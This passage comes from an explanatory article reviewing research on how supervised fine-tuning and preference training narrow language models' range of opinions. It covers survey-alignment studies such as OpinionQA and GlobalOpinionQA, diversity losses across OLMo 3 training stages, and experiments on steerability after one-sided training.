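To test this, they asked a small pretrained Llama 2 model and its chat version 434 questions on controversial topics, five times each. The chat model's answers were about eleven times as long and more alike. On average, two of its answers to the same question shared 36% of their distinct words, compared with 17% for the pretrained model. But GPT-4 classified most of the chat model's answers as presenting both sides, whereas the pretrained model usually just said yes or no. The chat model had lost distributional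 pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, when the pretrained model gave information that the chat model left out, GPT-4 tended to rate the answer containing it as unhelpful. If this is right, a test that counts positions across many samples exaggerates the loss, because each answer now contains several.

This defence has to hold on questions where several answers are reasonable. Giving fewer wrong answers to a sum is progress, but Karouzos and colleagues can separate such progress from real narrowing only on tasks with checkable answers. Lake and colleagues deserve credit for using disputed questions, but one of theirs asks about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where presenting both sides does little to improve an answer. Their label "both" also does not cover a third position, such as car-free streets with exemptions, or show whether an answer gives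 one side a paragraph and the other a clause.

The choice of judge is a more serious problem, because GPT-4 decided which missing information was helpful and has itself been through preference training. A judge with the majority's preferences might well rate a chatbot favourably even if it stopped mentioning the Pell Grant. People who hold a view, or who need the information, can better judge whether a model still provides it.

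The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, and it used models from 2023. When Lake and colleagues showed the pretrained model a few example answers, without training it further, its stances became more uniform too. Some narrowing may come from answering as an assistant.

### A single default may be legitimate

A chatbot needs a default when the prompt gives no perspective. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be a useful fallback, and give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Some answers, such as the safe dose of a medicine, shouldn't vary with the user's perspective. Ceron and colleagues point out that giving every opinion equal room could mean making room for defences of Nazism. The objection therefore has to concern what justifies a particular default, and whether raters'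 preferences are enough, rather than the use of defaults at all.

Coyne's answer depends on the kind of question. On medicine doses, raters provide evidence about a fact, so the developer should choose people who know the subject. On whether a word is offensive, they provide evidence about a community's standards, so the developer needs a cross-section of that community. Tone is largely up to the developer, which owns the product and has a reputation to protect. On political controversies, where reasonable people disagree and no shared standard settles the matter, Coyne favours leaving the decision to people with the authority to make it.

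Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. InstructGPT's contractors met neither condition. OpenAI screened them partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. That is a reasonable way to extend a developer's judgement about tone, but it gives a model's default response on abortion no more authority than the developer already had. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises such choices as the work of independent experts or representatives, and so appears to hand over responsibility for them.

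These distinctions also affect how we should judge a model that amplifies a majority, as in the case where the preference of 60% of raters appeared in 98% of outputs. If the ratings are evidence of what a community thinks, the model has misrepresented a 60–40 split. If they are votes by a body with authority, nothing has gone wrong, since in most votes the side with 60% wins. If they extend the developer's judgement, the other 40% have probably misjudged what the developer wanted. The mathematics alone therefore can't show that the narrowing is a fault.

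Even a well-justified default disadvantages people who disagree with it unless they can override it, and training can make it harder to override. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday decisions with two reasonable options. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they increasingly chose it even when explicitly instructed to answer from the opposite side. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse under RLHF and DPO.

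In most of the failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition questions alone restored both abilities in a Llama 3.1 model from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its default. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, so their experiments don't establish that released chatbots have this problem. The results suggest that a developer can combine a narrow default with a working override, provided somebody tests the override.

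An override also helps only users who know there is something to override. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't ask for an answer written for people who need it.

### One standard for everyone is at least consistent

Defenders can also argue that the narrower range of views is part of the benefit of preference training. A model that has learned its raters' dislike of soaking at least gives both flatmates the same verdict, as people expect of a referee. Coyne notes that an authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. For flatmates who mainly want the quarrel to end, almost any fixed rule may be better than replies that flatter each of them.

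This holds only if the reward model has learned a standard and not a habit of agreeing with the user. Even then, one side may find the standard unacceptable, because a consistent standard can still favour the other side. A referee who always ruled for the home team would give the same ruling whichever team complained. Similarly, the soaker can fairly ask why the washer's idea of consideration became the rule.

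People find it easier to accept losing one vote if they might win others. Coyne mentions this as a reason majority rule can bind those who disagree, though some philosophers remain sceptical. This reason is weaker when the same pool of raters judges every question. If those raters lean the same way on dishes, noise and child-rearing, the same users may lose every time, and a more consistent model makes this more certain.

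### The factual questions

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much range of views is worth giving up for consistency, and no experiment will settle that. But the two sides also disagree about facts that researchers can check:

- Whose opinions do trained models match? If raters' approval causes the lean, models should resemble their raters. A closer match to the pretraining text or to the developer's written policy would point to another cause.
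- Which training stage narrows a model? Answering this means comparing versions of the same model before and after each stage, on questions where several answers are reasonable. It also means finding out which models wrote the SFT data.
- Do verdicts follow the teller? If the flatmates hear different verdicts on the same facts, the defence from consistency fails.
- Does different feedback change the outputs? If developers changed only the raters and the model's answers on contested questions stayed the same, it would be hard to blame the original raters for them.

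## Whose opinions do trained models match?

To find out whose opinions a trained model matches, researchers have mostly asked it questions from opinion surveys and checked which group of people gave the most similar answers. This can show a resemblance fairly well, but only some studies compare a model before and after training, and even fewer separate preference training from SFT.

### OpinionQA

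*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later studies followed. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics such as guns, privacy and health. Pew records respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could calculate what share of each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, chose each answer. They gave the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the researchers took the probability of each answer letter, excluded refusals and rescaled the rest to add up to one.

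To compare a model with a group, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to shift, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If people answer "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". With N answers on the scale, the score for one question is

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

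and the researchers average it over all questions. Suppose half of a group picks the first of four answers and half picks the second. A model with the same split scores 1. A model that always picks the first answer has half of its probability one step out of place, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A model can therefore lose points just by becoming more certain, even if half the group agrees with it.

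The table gives the scores of davinci, an OpenAI model that was only pretrained, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
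| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the best-matched group changed from moderates to liberals, and from poorer people to richer ones. text-davinci-003 matches every group in the table less well than davinci does, although the change is often described as a shift towards liberal opinion. The drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals.

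The model's certainty probably explains much of the overall loss. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues also sharpened each group's opinions, giving nearly all the weight to the most common answer, and found that the model came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Counting only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though it no longer reflected the disagreement among them.

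The argument about pooled rewards predicts this pattern, in which a majority view becomes near-unanimous. But the study can't show that preference training caused it, because the step from davinci to text-davinci-003 includes everything OpenAI did after pretraining, and the companies had published only incomplete descriptions of their models. AI21's feedback-trained model still matched moderates best and broadly resembled the pretrained models, so using human feedback doesn't automatically produce the pattern seen at OpenAI.

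### Comparisons between countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats the answers as separate categories instead of points on a scale.

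The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they were far more concentrated on one option. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it answered "morally unacceptable" 74% of the time, though only about 31% of Russians did.

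Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. They mention this only in a footnote and give no figures, so the evidence is weak. Still, if optimising for the raters' approval had steadily moved the model towards American opinion, more RLHF should have brought it closer.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, made the before-and-after comparison that these studies lacked. They compared four open chat models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral, with their pretrained versions and, where the developers had released them, the SFT versions in between. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had answers from each of seven countries: the US, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia.

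Llama 2 Chat matches American opinion more closely, relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, than pretrained Llama 2 does. Pretrained Llama 2's answers matched American opinion better than Jordanian opinion by 0.3 percentage points, and the chat model's by 4.5. The same gap between American and Chinese opinion grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Pretrained Llama 2 matched Nigerians better than Americans by 2.5 points, while the chat model matched Americans better by 3.5. The other chat models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the US. The shifts are small but consistent, and they happened after pretraining.

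But only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The other three, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling, used preference data in which GPT-4 had judged the answers. A move towards American opinion therefore doesn't require American raters, at least not directly. GPT-4's judgements could reflect its own raters' views or the views in its pretraining text. Researchers can't isolate the effect of human preferences in Llama 2 Chat either, because Meta never released the SFT version.

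Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model behind Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. The US came second overall, after Morocco. The reward model seems to favour American opinions, but its ranking barely correlated with those the researchers derived from the Starling language model itself. The language model's rankings resembled those of other models built on Mistral, including the pretrained version.

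They think the reward had little chance to change the answers because the prompts used in preference training probably contained few questions of this kind. If so, a biased reward can leave a model's answers on a topic unchanged, and researchers who find a bias in a reward model still need to check whether the language model learned it.

Another test compared how well models serve American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Each model read the transcript of a word game in which one player gave hints, then had to guess the secret word. The pretrained models did about equally badly with all three groups. In the version of Mistral that became Zephyr, SFT, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised accuracy by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference training changed accuracy much less, so most of the gap between the groups came from SFT.

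### Models in 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys cover many more models, but usually only in their finished form. In 2026, The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models, according to extracts in the Why Evolution Is True blog post *More biases of AI models* (2026). The survey places countries on two axes, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. Most models were more secular and more favourable to self-expression than the countries nearest to them on these axes. Some went beyond even Sweden, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

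The Economist also asked the models questions from a regular poll of American voters. Nearly all of them favoured affirmative action for women and minorities, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative one. The Grok models from Elon Musk's xAI were closer to the centre on economics but as liberal as the others on social issues.

A Washington Post investigation found a similar lean in chatbots' arguments. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, leaned left in most cases. The lean is not inevitable, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

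It seems unlikely that American, Chinese and conservative developers all hired raters with the same politics. Similar pretraining text, or training on one another's outputs, would explain the shared lean more simply. The Economist's results for Talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931, support the pretraining explanation. Talkie rated God as extremely important and expressed more belief in law and order than any of the leading models did. Changing the text evidently changes the values a lot. But Talkie differs from modern chatbots in many other ways, so its results don't show where their positions come from.

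Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found more variety by asking indirectly. Because multiple-choice surveys may not reflect what a model writes in ordinary use, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using prompts that didn't mention opinions. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers tagged the figures by ideology and repeated the exercise in each official UN language the model supported. The study has since been published in npj Artificial Intelligence, as Dolan reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026).

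American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability more than Grok did, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

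Most developers disclose too little about how they build their models, so Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify why models differ, although their title implies a cause. They suggest that the differences between regions reflect design choices as well as language, but those choices include the selection of training texts, SFT and RLHF. Gemini and Grok could differ because of their raters, their pretraining data or instructions from Google and xAI.

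A single pool of raters can't by itself explain why the same model gives different opinions in different languages. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. The Economist cites related work by Hannah Waight of the University of Oregon and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less media freedom a country had, the more its language produced answers favourable to its government. The researchers attribute this to state-controlled media in the training text.

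In GlobalOpinionQA, the Anthropic model's answers to questions in Russian still resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion. This is compatible with the other findings, because changing the language could move a model's answers a long way without making Russian opinion their closest match.

### What developers have disclosed about their raters

Researchers need to know who a model's raters were to test whether its opinions came from them. OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT contractors were mostly young, college-educated English speakers from the US and Southeast Asia, with almost nobody over 65. Anthropic's human feedback for the model in GlobalOpinionQA came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US Census. Meta kept the preference data for Llama 2 Chat private. Ryan and colleagues note that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT have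 included no rater demographics.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's models matched, such as liberals and graduates, fitted the description of the InstructGPT contractors. This is probably the best-known evidence that raters shape a model's opinions, but the researchers declined to conclude that they had detected the raters' influence. OpenAI had not published the data or the list of raters behind the models it sold, and those raters may not have been the InstructGPT contractors.

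The match is also weaker than it looks. OpinionQA covers only people living in the US, so it couldn't have shown a resemblance to opinion in Southeast Asia, where many of the contractors lived. None of the contractors were older people, which fits the models' poor match with people over 65, but the pretrained models also matched older people poorly, and no rater had scored their answers. The internet text they learned from may contain less writing by older people. The politics of OpenAI's models also varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

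Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a model's opinions don't simply follow its raters' demographics. Two in five Americans chose a strong economy over a good democracy, but the model almost never did, even though its feedback came from a pool that resembled the US population. Training may have amplified a modest majority, Constitutional AI may have shifted the model's opinions, or the raters may have held views that were unusual for their age and background. People who take on paid rating work may differ from their neighbours in ways that a census doesn't record.

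### From resemblance to cause

A better test changes only the feedback. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed: 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. To make training data, they rewrote part of each set in 25 ways and mixed the two groups' majority answers in eleven proportions, from all one group's answers to all the other's.

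They then took pretrained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models and trained them with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, reinforcement learning, or both. In the main experiments, every stage before the last used an equal mix of the two groups' answers. So when the last stage was DPO or reinforcement learning, they could trace any new lean towards a group to that stage.

The models moved towards whichever group supplied more of the answers. On questions that the training data covered, they exaggerated that group's majority. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the model agreed with that group on more than 70% of the questions where it took either side. All the training methods had this effect, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, though it was weakest when reinforcement learning came last. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but they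 still moved towards the larger group. They also did so on questions left out of training, but by less.

So one-sided feedback can make a model match a group's opinions, even on questions nobody rated. But Liu and colleagues trained their models directly on opinion questions paired with a group's answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data contains few signals that clear.

A second experiment shows why it is unsafe to infer the cause of a match from the match itself. Liu and colleagues used SFT to produce eleven versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that sided with Democrats 99% of the time. They then trained these versions further on various mixtures of answers. A second round of SFT with roughly balanced answers removed the lean, whatever its direction. With DPO, balanced answers left each version close to where it started,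 and neutralising a strong lean took a clear majority of answers from the other side.

Anyone who surveyed one of those DPO models would get partisan answers and might well blame the preference data, even though it was perfectly balanced. In real training, the starting lean could come from SFT or pretraining. Dierking and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment with survey answers from politically opposed groups, note that their pretrained model didn't start out neutral.

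The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a group's ratings may not change a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues trained a Llama model with PPO on pairs that always favoured the supportive answer on immigration, and its support didn't change. When the pairs always favoured the opposing answer, support fell by only two points. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty kept the model close to its SFT version, and a smaller penalty did allow larger shifts. The same raters could therefore change one model's opinions a lot and another's very little, depending on the size of the penalty, which developers seldom publish.

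A model can also pass its lean on to other models. When Liu and colleagues used their partisan Llama models as teachers for smaller models, the smaller models took on the teachers' preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4's judgements and ChatGPT's answers carried some of OpenAI's raters' opinions into other companies' models. Removing political questions from machine-written training data wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

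## Which training stage narrows a model, and what is lost?

At first, researchers mostly blamed RLHF for making models' answers more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on a summarising task. According to Shypula, Li and colleagues' account in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied in wording and meaning. Murthy, Ullman and Hu concluded in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (2024) that alignment reduces models' "conceptual diversity".

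Later studies disagreed about which stage narrows a model most. Karouzos and colleagues cite one on storytelling that found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO, and another on reasoning that attributed the drop to SFT. They suspected that the training data might explain the disagreement, because earlier work had not separated the effect of the data from that of the method.

### Wording, meaning and viewpoint

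These studies also use "diversity" to mean different things. Lexical diversity is variety of wording. Semantic diversity is variety of meaning, which researchers usually estimate by using a neural network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how far apart the embeddings are. Viewpoint diversity is variety in the positions the answers take, and is the kind that matters for a model's range of views.

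The three can change independently. "Leaving dishes overnight is rude" and "It's inconsiderate to let plates sit until morning" express the same view in almost entirely different words. "Soaking is fine" and "Soaking isn't fine" are opposite views, but they share most of their words, and their embeddings may also be close together because both are about soaking. If semantic diversity falls, the model may have dropped a position, but it may also have dropped an irrelevant tangent or, like the chat model that Lake and colleagues tested, started presenting both sides in most of its answers.

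After post-training, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 wrote stories that were more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, their lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Karouzos and colleagues also used a measure that comes closer to capturing differences in viewpoint. A classifier estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict each other on balance. On prompts about contested topics, the reasoning version stayed above 1 after training, while the ordinary chat version fell below 1. The reasoning version might still express several positions, but the researchers say they can't distinguish that from incoherence. The classifier also compares answers sentence by sentence in order,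 so it could misclassify two answers that make the same points in a different order.

### Where variety falls in OLMo 3

The developers of OLMo 3 released the model after each training stage, so researchers can find which stage narrows it. The reasoning and chat versions both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The reasoning version's SFT examples came from two other models, while the chat version's came from a broader mixture. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks.

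On average, SFT removed 62% of the pretrained model's semantic diversity in the reasoning version, and DPO removed another 4%. In the chat version, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. The two versions kept similar shares of the original diversity, 34% in the reasoning version and 38% in the chat version.

The results behind these averages differ by task. The table gives the semantic diversity scores for PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics, and XSum, a summarising task. A score of 0 would mean all 16 answers had the same meaning.

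| Stage | PRISM, chat | PRISM, reasoning | XSum, chat | XSum, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| After SFT | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.282 | 0.090 |
| After DPO | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.064 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.092 |

In the chat version, DPO removed more variety from the summaries than SFT did. On contested topics, however, SFT accounted for 84% of the chat version's total loss of variety and nearly all of the reasoning version's. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT shifts a model's stances more than ordinary preference training does.

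SFT doesn't always narrow a model, though. The chat version's SFT started from the reasoning version's SFT model and raised the PRISM score from 0.100 to 0.141. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partial recovery to the broader data, and advise developers who want varied answers not to rely on examples from only one or two models. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they analysed existing models and did not vary the data themselves. The chat version's examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning.

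The study also can't show what human approval does to a model, because the chat version's DPO data included pairs that a GPT model had judged, and the reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that passed a check. If anything, the study shows that a model can lose most of its variety without new human ratings, although the models that wrote the SFT examples may have passed on the effects of earlier ratings.

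Another branch of OLMo 3 skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It kept 93% of the original diversity on average, and at least 90% on PRISM. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make answers uniform. But this branch improved much less. Its models solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning version and 80% for the chat version. A judging model chose its stories over the pretrained model's about half the time. The branch may have kept its variety on open-ended tasks mainly because training changed little there.

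On contested topics, at least, users can't recover the lost variety by switching off the model's reasoning. Doing so might be expected to help, since a reasoning model settles on an answer before it starts writing one. But Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning version answer directly and report that this didn't restore variety. That holds for PRISM, where the score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. On summaries, semantic diversity roughly doubled, but quality fell sharply on at least one of the tasks.

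### Supervised fine-tuning on its own

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested SFT without later preference training on six models from different developers. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, and measured the overlap in words and phrases between a model's answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short instructions, the overlap rose from 14 to 45 in OLMo 2, from 13 to 45 in a Mistral model and from 8 to 36 in Pythia. These three models had only been pretrained before SFT, so earlier preference training can't explain the result.

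The other three models also gave more similar answers, except that Qwen 3's overlap on story prompts fell slightly, from 25 to 22. Qwen 3 had already been through its developer's post-training, and it kept trying to reason step by step even when asked for a story. The researchers take this as a reason to study SFT on models that have only been pretrained.

They suggest two causes. Training on a small dataset teaches a model the dataset's common patterns at the expense of its rare ones, and it also makes the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. Standard SFT minimises −log p at every word, where p is the model's probability for the next word of the example answer. One alternative they tried, focal loss, multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^γ. With γ at 2, a word with a probability of 90% keeps 1% of its weight, while a word with a probability of 30% keeps 49%, so rare patterns count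 for relatively more. Another formula limits forgetting by discouraging overconfidence. Each made the answers less alike than standard SFT did.

Combining the two ideas worked best. In the three models that had only been pretrained, the combined formula avoided about three-quarters of the rise in overlap on short instructions, while a judging model's quality score fell by only 0.2 or 0.3 points out of 5. This indirectly supports the proposed causes and suggests that much of the uniformity comes from how developers usually do SFT, not from imitation itself. Overlap measures wording, but a second benchmark, which uses a classifier to count answers with distinct meanings, ranked the formulas in much the same order. Neither test measures whether the answers express different opinions.

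### Counting only adequate answers

One formula that Klypa and Cherednichenko tested produced by far the most varied answers and also by far the worst. Shypula and colleagues therefore propose measuring diversity only among answers that meet a quality standard.

They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks that described an input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. A program counted as adequate if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two adequate programs counted as different if they gave different outputs. Comparing outputs avoids the need for embeddings, and programs with different variable names but identical outputs count as the same. They compared pretrained, SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama models, with 32 programs for each task.

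Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models were less diverse than SFT models by an embedding-based measure, but produced more distinct working programs. Their working programs repeated each other more often, but they wrote so many more of them that the total variety still rose. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 working programs out of 32, and 9 of them do different things. After preference training, it might write 25 working programs, of which 15 do different things. The share of working programs that are distinct falls from 90% to 60%, but the user has six more distinct programs to choose from. Preference-trained models also did better than SFT models on 100 creative writing prompts, with a GPT model judging quality and similarity.

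Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that the share of lost diversity due to removing errors depends on the task. They measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. For one set of coding problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the lost variety had consisted of mistakes. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics and 83% for following precise formatting instructions.

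We can test whether a program runs, but we have no similar test for whether "soaking is fine" is an adequate answer to the flatmates. If we judged adequacy by what most raters prefer, we would count the loss of a minority view as the removal of an error. The result for programs shows that a fall in raw diversity can hide a gain, but not how often this happens with opinions.

In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues, mostly at the University of Copenhagen, compared 27 models' answers on 155 topics with the results of a basic web search. The models' answers were less varied than the search results, though newer models were more varied than older ones. This improvement is evidence against the idea that developers' growing use of post-training must make models ever more uniform. But the study didn't compare models with their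 own earlier training stages, so it doesn't show whether pretraining, SFT or preference training is responsible for the gap between models and search.

### Training a model towards one side

All these studies measure what a model says by default. The one-sided training experiments by Dierking and colleagues also test whether the model can still give the missing answers when asked.

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one matching each end of a cultural dimension described by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

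| Dimension | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Defend your view against a team leader's | Defer to the leader's experience |
| Individualism | Put the group's goals first | Put personal goals first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave travel plans open | Set the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement | Value relationships and work-life balance | Value career standing and earnings |
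| Long-term orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Favour thrift and persistence for later benefit |
| Indulgence | Curb recreation that seems excessive | Welcome recreation for its enjoyment |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs per model and setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. To see whether the effects would spread, they left all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on the other topics, out of training.

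They then tested each model in three ways. They measured its default with a neutral prompt. To test steerability, they described one side as a principle and instructed the model to answer by it, counting a question only if the model followed the instruction for both sides. To test recognition, they gave the same description but asked which of the two actions expressed it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 on new questions. The default starts at 50% because it is averaged over a training run towards each side. The last column shows the results after a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

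| Share of new questions | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The effect spread to topics not covered in training. On work and family questions, the model chose the trained side 99% of the time and followed both instructions on about 1% of questions. It had apparently learned a general preference, such as favouring collective goals, and not just the answers to particular questions.

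These multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the loss. When the researchers removed the two options and let Llama answer in its own words, a judging model rated the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When no side was requested, training moved the answers from 4.0 to 6.1, towards the trained side. When asked for the opposite side, the model scored 5.1 for following the instruction, down from 6.3 before training, so its answers still leaned the way the user had asked, but less strongly. Such a model might well defend soaking if a soaker asked it to, even though it would hardly ever pick soaking from a list.

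The default can also narrow without much loss of steerability. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini moved almost entirely to the trained side at every KL weight tested. At a weight of 2, it could still recognise and follow both sides on more than 80% of questions. At 0.05, it could do each on fewer than 25%. A developer who checked only the default would have seen little difference between the two models.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. The default depended strongly on the KL weight: Llama chose the trained side on 52% of questions at a weight of 0.2, hardly more than before training, and on 90% at 0.02. Steerability in the multiple-choice test also fell faster with a smaller KL weight. In free text, a smaller weight if anything left models more steerable. Models trained with a weight of 0.001 ended with a steerability score of 5.4, compared with 4.3 for those trained with 0.1, but the length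 of training mattered more than the KL weight.

Some of this may be general damage to the model rather than a lost perspective. After training with a KL weight of 0.1, Llama gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, so it would mostly have written something that wasn't an answer. At KL weights of 0.002 and 0.001, about a third of its free-text answers were malformed. The training compared the two options only with each other, and nothing in it stopped their combined probability from falling. Ordinary RLHF scores answers the model has written, so it might not cause the same damage.

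### When the preferences disagree

Real raters rarely agree on everything, so Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table shows how often the resulting models chose the majority's side by default.

| Training preferences | KL weight 0.2 | KL weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| 25% reversed | 58% | 93% |
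| 45% reversed | 47% | 70% |

With a weak KL penalty, the result was the same even when a quarter of the preferences pointed the other way. The argument about pooled rewards predicts this, but the reward models had learned much smaller leads than the theory assumes. For a 75–25 split, the best-fitting lead under the Bradley–Terry formula is 1.1 points, while the typical leads in these reward models were between 0.03 and 0.26. But at a KL weight of 0.001, even a 0.03-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by about ten trillion.

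The 55–45 case is milder because the reward model favoured the majority's side on only about two-thirds of new questions, close to the language model's 70%. When a majority is slim, a reward model may therefore fail to learn a consistent preference for optimisation to amplify. The language model could still have assigned a very high probability to one answer on each question, but the side it favoured varied between questions.

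Random reversals are an imperfect stand-in for a minority of people. Each training question had a single verdict, and the dissenting verdicts followed no pattern. The experiment doesn't cover a real minority that might disagree consistently about one subject, such as religion or child-rearing, in which case a reward model could learn to score answers on that subject differently. It also doesn't cover subjects where raters split on each question, in which case the reward model could lose the minority's view.

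### Cannot or will not

A model that fails to give the other side's answer when asked may be unable to identify that answer, or it may be able to identify it and still give its usual one. The recognition test was meant to distinguish these explanations by changing only the task in the steering prompts. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed at recognition, which points to the first explanation. On a smaller group of questions, the model recognised the other side's answer but did not give it when asked.

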